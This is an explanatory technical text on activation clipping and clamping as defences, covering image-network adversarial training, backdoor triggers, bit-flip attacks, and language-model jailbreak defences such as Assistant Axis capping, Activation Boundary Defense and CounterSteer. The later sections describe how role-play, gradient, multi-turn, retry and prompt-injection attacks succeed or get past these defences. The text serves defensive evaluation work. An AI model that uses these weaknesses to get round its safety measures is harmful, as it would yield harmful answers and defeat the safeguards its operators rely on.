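Against small changes to every pixel, developers usually combine activation rules with adversarial training, so it is easy to credit the rule with robustness that came from the training. Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average loss on the worst allowed version of each picture:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

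The developer attacks each batch of training pictures with a few steps of PGD, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. To measure what a rule adds, the developer needs to train a second network in the same way but without the rule.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides such comparisons for soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount t, stopping at zero. With t = 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a value of 0.05 becomes 0. Unlike JumpReLU's threshold, this function has no jump.

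The rule is part of a layer that tries to describe its input with a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The layer

1. makes a first estimate of how strongly each pattern is present;
2. rebuilds the input from those patterns and computes the remaining error;
3. corrects the estimate to reduce the error;
4. applies soft-thresholding, so that only the most useful patterns remain;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 a few times.

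Earlier dictionary networks minimised the squared error. Without adversarial training, such a network was more robust to random noise after tuning, but its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 0.13%. Hou and colleagues added the absolute error as a second term. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images, PORT adds generated images, and HAT adds deliberately mislabelled examples.

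| Training | Ordinary layers | Dictionary, squared error | Dictionary, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.14% | 43.70% | 52.90% |
| TRADES | 36.40% | 34.90% | 47.20% |
| PORT | 55.14% | 54.00% | 56.30% |
| HAT | 53.16% | 54.30% | 59.07% |

Both dictionary versions use soft-thresholding, but the version with only the squared error performs about as well as ordinary layers and sometimes worse. Most of the gain therefore comes from the absolute error, which limits the influence of large errors much as clipping does. An error of r changes the squared-error correction in proportion to r, but changes the absolute-error correction by ±½ regardless of the size of r. The limit is only partial because the layer mixes the two corrections with a learned weight β. If β = 0.5, an error of 10 contributes 5.25 instead of 10, and a larger error contributes more.

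Adversarially trained networks often become less robust on test pictures late in training, and part of the gain also comes from avoiding this decline. The ordinary network's robust accuracy peaked at 48.01% and averaged 44.90% at the end, while the new network's peaked at 55.66% and averaged 54.94%. The gain is about 10 percentage points at the end of training, but 7.7 if developers keep the best version of each network.

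Hou and colleagues tested for masking with BPDA, replacing soft-thresholding with the identity function in the backward pass. Accuracy barely changed, from 53.29% to 53.20% at 8/255 and from 12.45% to 12.44% at 64/255. This is good evidence that soft-thresholding does not hide the gradient, but most of the gain did not come from soft-thresholding. The absolute-error correction is more likely to cause masking. It is implemented as r/(2(|r| + 0.001)), whose slope is 500 at r = 0 but only about 0.05 at r = 0.1. The squared-error part still adds a slope of β, so the gradient may remain useful. A BPDA attack that replaces the absolute-error correction would test directly whether it masks the gradient.

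Other results are evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy was 52.90% under AutoAttack, which includes a search that doesn't use gradients, close to the 53.22% under PGD. Adversarial examples made on other networks also reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* allows a more direct separation of rule and training. Its module selects some of a layer's channels (groups of units that detect the same feature at different positions) and computes

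f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

where s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ is the total for the selected channels. It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If s₁ = 999 and s₂ = 9, then f = 1/3, so the selected channels keep two-thirds of their strength and the others keep one-third. During training, the module also reverses the sign of the adjustment to produce amplified activations. The training loss penalises the network if it does worse with attenuated activations on attacked pictures than with amplified ones.

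The developers also tested the trained network with the module switched off. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Trained with the module, switched on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

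Under AutoAttack, the total gain is 3.00 percentage points. Of this, 2.44 points remain when the module is off, so applying the rule at test time adds only 0.56. This split is approximate because the network was trained with the module on, but it suggests that the module helps mainly by changing what the network learns.

Under PGD, switching the module on appears to add 7.10 points. Most of that benefit disappears under AutoAttack, so PGD misses many adversarial examples when the module is on. The usual checks for gradient masking did not reveal this, because accuracy fell with more steps and larger budgets, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. The module also uses random noise when selecting channels. If the noise stays on at test time, an evaluator should average over it with EOT, but the published checks do not include EOT.

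### Capping activations against backdoors

Clipping serves a different purpose against a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training pictures to make the network give a chosen label. The trigger has to outweigh the evidence for a picture's real class, and it often does so with unusually large activations, which clipping can limit.

In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) cap the activations in a trained network. They use a small set of clean images to choose an upper limit for each channel, keeping the logits on those images close to their original values while reducing the largest margin that any input can produce. A second version of the defence also flags an image if capping reduces its margin by an unusually large amount.

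The table gives the share of pictures with a trigger that received the attacker's label on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | No defence | Cap | Cap and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 99.41% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Warping of the whole picture | 96.25% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole picture | 99.26% | 26.19% | 0.45% |

The chessboard trigger changes pixel values by 3/255 and produces activations only slightly larger than those of clean pictures, so a cap low enough to stop it would also remove normal activity. Results with this trigger also varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for the cap alone. On networks without a backdoor, the cap reduced clean accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47%, and the version with the comparison to 88.99%.

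Wang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who controlled the training, knew the defence and had the defender's clean pictures. The attacker alternated between estimating the caps and retraining the network with a penalty for any triggered activation above its cap. With a weak penalty, the attack succeeded against the cap on 2.48% of pictures. With the strongest penalty, it succeeded on 53.08%, but the network's clean accuracy before any defence fell from about 90% to 77.77%, which might make a user suspicious. The version with the comparison kept the success rate below 6% throughout.

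This test used the small patch, against which the cap already worked well. An attacker who knew about the cap could choose the chessboard instead. When Wang and colleagues trained that trigger to affect only one class, it succeeded against the cap on an average of 57.96% of pictures without adaptation, and on 4.56% against the version with the comparison. The adaptive result is reasonable evidence for the defence against patch triggers, but it does not cover the chessboard, which is the cap's weakest case.

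### When the damage stays within the limits

Clipping to a normal range also fails when values inside that range can do the damage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who change a stored model instead of its input. They can do this with Rowhammer, which changes bits in a computer's memory by accessing neighbouring rows very frequently.

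Quantised networks store most weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, so flipping one bit can change a weight only slightly. But they usually keep a few values in 32 bits, such as the constants that layers add to their sums, and flipping a high-order bit in one of these can change it enormously. The attack flipped no more than 32 randomly chosen bits in such values and reduced six image and speech recognition networks to random guessing in at least 89.8% of runs.

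Abumandour and colleagues tested Ranger, a defence that clips each activation layer's output at the largest value it reached on a sample of the training data. Ranger did not change the success rate of a bit-flip attack on any of the six networks. Quantised layers already clip their outputs to a fixed range, and Ranger's limits were identical to that range in 91% of the activation layers. A flipped bit pushes a channel's output to its limit for every input, and clipping does not lower that output because it is still within the allowed range.

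In the ten-patch example, a vote stuck at −1 did little harm because the attacker could not affect the other nine. A stuck channel, however, feeds into later layers and changes many other activations. In the median test on ResNet-18, one flip in a 32-bit value changed 54% of the network's activations by more than 10%, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight. Even with stricter limits on each channel of every operation, including the logits, the attack still succeeded at least 96.8% of the time on five of the networks. On ResNet-50, these limits reduced the attack's success rate from 89.8% to 66.5%.

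## Does clamping a language model's activations protect it from jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Training chat models to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop every jailbreak, so some researchers have tried restricting the model's activations while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. One defence keeps the activation from falling below a set minimum along a single direction, and another moves many of the numbers closer to their usual values.

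### A floor under the assistant persona

Many jailbreaks tell the model to play a character who would go along with the request. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its default persona, the helpful assistant, towards some other character. They

1. had the model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, with five different instructions per role;
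2. used a second language model to pick out the answers that fully took on the role;
3. averaged the activations within each role, and then across roles;
4. subtracted the result from the average activation of the model's default answers.

They call this direction the Assistant Axis. Let v be the axis scaled to length 1. The projection of an activation h on the axis is v·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is higher when the model is closer to its default persona. Activation capping replaces h with

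h − v·min(v·h − t, 0)

where t is a fixed limit. Despite the name, t is a floor. If the projection is at least t, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to t.

In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 4, the activation (1, 2) has a projection of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below t. The rule adds 1.8 times v and returns (2.08, 3.44), whose projection is 4. The activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

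Lu and colleagues tested capping on two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the floor, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of projections measured on 912,000 answers. They tried these floors on blocks of neighbouring layers of different sizes and depths, looking for the setting that best reduced harmful answers without making the model less capable. The 25th percentile did best in both models, with capping at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They note that this floor is close to the average projection of the model's default answers. Many ordinary activations must therefore fall below it, so capping also changes answers to harmless questions.

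### Results on role-play jailbreaks

The test set had 1,100 jailbreaks covering 44 kinds of harm. Each told the model to play a harmful character and then asked that character a question. Without capping, the jailbreaks led to harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Lu and colleagues found no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

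The 60% is a relative reduction. Applied to success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, it would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor and layers using the same 1,100 jailbreaks, and they describe no separate set for checking the choice. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because with 1,100 prompts, a 30% success rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A more serious limit is that every prompt asks the model to play a character, which is what the axis measures. The result is therefore little evidence about jailbreaks that don't try to change the model's persona.

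Some evidence suggests that a floor would help. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, it very rarely gave a harmful answer if its activations had been near the assistant end of the axis. But the correlation between projection and harm was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet "demon" led to more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far the model is from its usual persona, while harm depends partly on which other persona it has adopted.

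Lu and colleagues also replayed whole conversations with capping switched on. In one, the user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information for illegal trading. The capped model still accepted the role, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused. In others, where a distressed user gradually drew the model away from its default persona, the capped model encouraged the user to seek other people's company instead of supporting their isolation. The replays reused the original user messages, so no user tried a new approach after the capped model refused.

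*Where is the Mind?* (2026) applied capping to one of these conversations only while Qwen was writing, and the projection stayed near the assistant end during its answers. Capping guarantees this at the capped layers, whatever the model writes. A high projection there is therefore not itself evidence of safety, and we can only judge whether capping worked by reading the answers.

### The same floor in other languages

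Lu and colleagues computed the axis and the floor from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the calculation for Qwen in 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Two separate English calculations had a similarity of 0.969, but the similarity to English was only 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Moving a Swahili activation by 1 along the English axis therefore moves it only 0.378 along the Swahili axis.

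The floor transferred even less well. The model's average default activation lies above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and usually further below in languages with fewer web pages. Capping with the English floor would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30, most of all in the languages where the model is already weakest.

Yoo and colleagues tested steering, which adds a fixed amount of v regardless of the projection, but did not measure how capping affects those answers. On one role-play jailbreak in nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis worked better than using the English one at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. The English axis may be good enough for some purposes,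 but the English floor needs recalculating for each language.

### Activation Boundary Defense

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, clamp many numbers in the activation instead of one direction. They recorded the last token's activation for about 32,500 prompts in Vicuna-7B, a chat model without additional safety training. Plainly harmful requests, which the model mostly refused, formed a cluster, and jailbreaks fell outside it, especially in the early and middle layers. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model detects harm reliably only inside the cluster, whose edge they call the safety boundary. Their Activation Boundary Defense (ABD) pushes activations back inside, so that the model's existing training makes it refuse.

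One experiment tested the idea of a boundary by moving the activations of harmful requests in random directions. The model refused over 99% of the requests when their activations were left unchanged, and refusals dropped sharply once the shift passed a certain distance, between 10 and 20 in the earliest layer. Like random sampling around an image, this method measures the typical distance at which the model fails, while an attacker would look for the shortest distance.

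ABD replaces a number x in the activation with

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the layer's average value and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The result always stays within α of the average. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, values chosen for illustration, 0.2 becomes 0.199, 2 becomes 1.52 and 10 becomes just under 2. Ordinary values hardly change, while extreme ones move a long way.

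An automated search chose the layers, the constants and the fraction of activations to clamp. It weighted refusing jailbreaks at 80% and leaving layers untouched at 20%. All the jailbreaks in the search came from one version of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find text to add to a request. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each of two models refused. AutoDAN also searches automatically for a prompt, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception places the request inside a story.

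| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B with ABD | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

Gao and colleagues report an average success rate of over 98% against jailbreaks. Llama-2 averages 98.4% if unattacked requests are included, but it already refused most of these prompts without the defence. Vicuna-7B averages 69.5% across the four attacks. In a larger test on Vicuna-7B with 520 requests and six attacks, the average was 86.5% even with unattacked requests included, and the model refused only 20.8% of AutoDAN prompts.

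ABD worked best against GCG, the kind of attack used to tune it, and helped less against the others. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model needs good safety training before ABD can work well. The average quality score for ordinary answers went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, so ABD did not achieve its results by making the model refuse everything.

The refusal rates are less reliable than they look, because any answer containing a phrase such as "Sorry" or "As an AI" counts as a refusal, even if it then gives harmful instructions. Lu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful, which suits the question better. Their judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

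### What clamping does to the gradient

When the projection v·h is below the floor t, capping makes the derivative along v zero. The rule returns h + (t − v·h)v, so if an earlier change in the model moves h by a small amount δ along v, the first term gains δv, the correction loses δv, and the output stays the same. A movement at right angles to v does not change the projection and passes through in full. In matrix form, the derivative is I − vvᵀ below the floor and I above it, where I is the identity matrix.

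In the example with v = (0.6, 0.8), suppose the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the rule's two outputs is (2, 1). Its component along v is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2. When the activation's component along v is below the floor, the rule removes this part of the gradient and passes back (2, 1) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The gradient's length falls from 2.24 to 1.

A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction from the gradient at each capped layer usually leaves most of the gradient intact. Complete gradient masking is therefore less likely than with a cap on a returned score. The missing direction may still matter a great deal to a search for role-play jailbreaks. Above the floor, the gradient can point towards a lower projection. A search that follows it eventually reaches the floor, where the gradient along that direction becomes zero.

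The zero slope is nevertheless correct, because once the projection is below the floor, lowering it further by any amount has no effect at that layer. Capping would stop every harmful answer if they all depended on a low projection, but other directions may lead to the same answer, and the layers after the last capped one can move the activation again. Capping guarantees a minimum projection for every prompt, but this doesn't limit the final output in the way that limiting each vote limits a sum of votes. If an attack fails after losing the signal along v, other routes to a harmful answer may still be open.

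Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that a defence that intervenes only when an activation looks abnormal does nothing against a harmful prompt whose activation looks normal at the layer being checked. In November 2026 Mitra reported that errors in the code had left the paper's experimental results unsupported, but the argument does not depend on them. It applies to capping whenever a harmful prompt keeps the projection above the floor. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could find such prompts, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that they are rare among ordinary role-play prompts.

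ABD could affect gradients more, because it can flatten many numbers at once. The slope of its rule is αβ(1 − tanh²(β(x − μ))). With the earlier constants, the slope is 0.99 at x = 0.2, 0.42 at x = 2 and about 0.0002 at x = 10. In the 16-bit numbers language models often use, tanh(5) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope at x = 10 is zero, as in Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks.

There appears to be no published test of whether capping masks gradients. Lu and colleagues report no attacks that were designed with knowledge of capping or that use gradients from the capped model, so the 60% reduction has been shown only for a fixed set of prompts. A useful test would compare gradient attacks on the capped model with attacks that need no gradients, and would include jailbreaks that don't rely on role-play.

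### Adaptive tests of related defences

CounterSteer (Russinovich, 2026), a defence against prompt injection, has faced such a test. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model reads while working for someone else. CounterSteer subtracts a fixed direction from the activations of all retrieved text. Across five models, it reduced the success rate of attacks held back for testing from 21–100% to 0–17%.

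When the attacker had the exact direction and could compute gradients through the defended model, 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the gradient attack was weak. On the undefended model, adding its optimised text to the injections reduced the number that succeeded from 26 of 52 to 22. A gradient-free search over different wordings succeeded against the defended model in 3 of 18 cases where the attacker wanted an unauthorised action, and in 13 of 18 where the attacker only wanted to alter a detail of an authorised one. Russinovich acknowledges that the defence only partly resists the latter kind of attack.

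In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) changed the model's parameters instead of clamping its activations at run time. They trained the model so that a disguised request produces nearly the same activations as the plain request just before the model starts to answer. They then trained an attacking model against each of five defended models. The jailbreaks succeeded almost every time without the defence, and almost never on three of the five models with it. This is the best evidence here that working on activations can stop jailbreaks from an attacker who adapts, though it doesn't carry over directly to clamping.

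The same training was less reliable against prompt injection. On Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, it stopped nearly all attacks from fixed test sets but did not hold up against the trained attacker. On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, a rival method that trains the model's outputs did better on the fixed tests but worse against the trained attacker, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against the rival and 37.0% against training on activations.

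An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. *Circuit breakers* are a defence that interrupts harmful answers by acting on the model's internal representations. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that about 3.8% of attacks on a standard test set succeeded against them, but that automated attacks over several turns succeeded about 54% of the time in a later evaluation. Gao and colleagues tested ABD only on single prompts, a limit they acknowledge.

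Repeated attempts also help attackers. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, studied defences that rewrite prompts or check answers but do not change activations. When they allowed ten attempts per request, attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. Against their strongest defence on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0%. Most of the increase on that model remained when the attacker could not see the answers, so the increase came mainly from the extra attempts.

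Retries could matter even more for capping, because more single attempts get through. If 30% succeeded and each attempt were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may refuse some requests however the attacker words them. In Bayoumi and colleagues' test, where each attempt had a 9.7% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have succeeded at least once 64% of the time, but the measured rate was 45.0%. Still, a clamp that stops 60% of otherwise successful single attempts could stop a much smaller share of attackers who keep trying.
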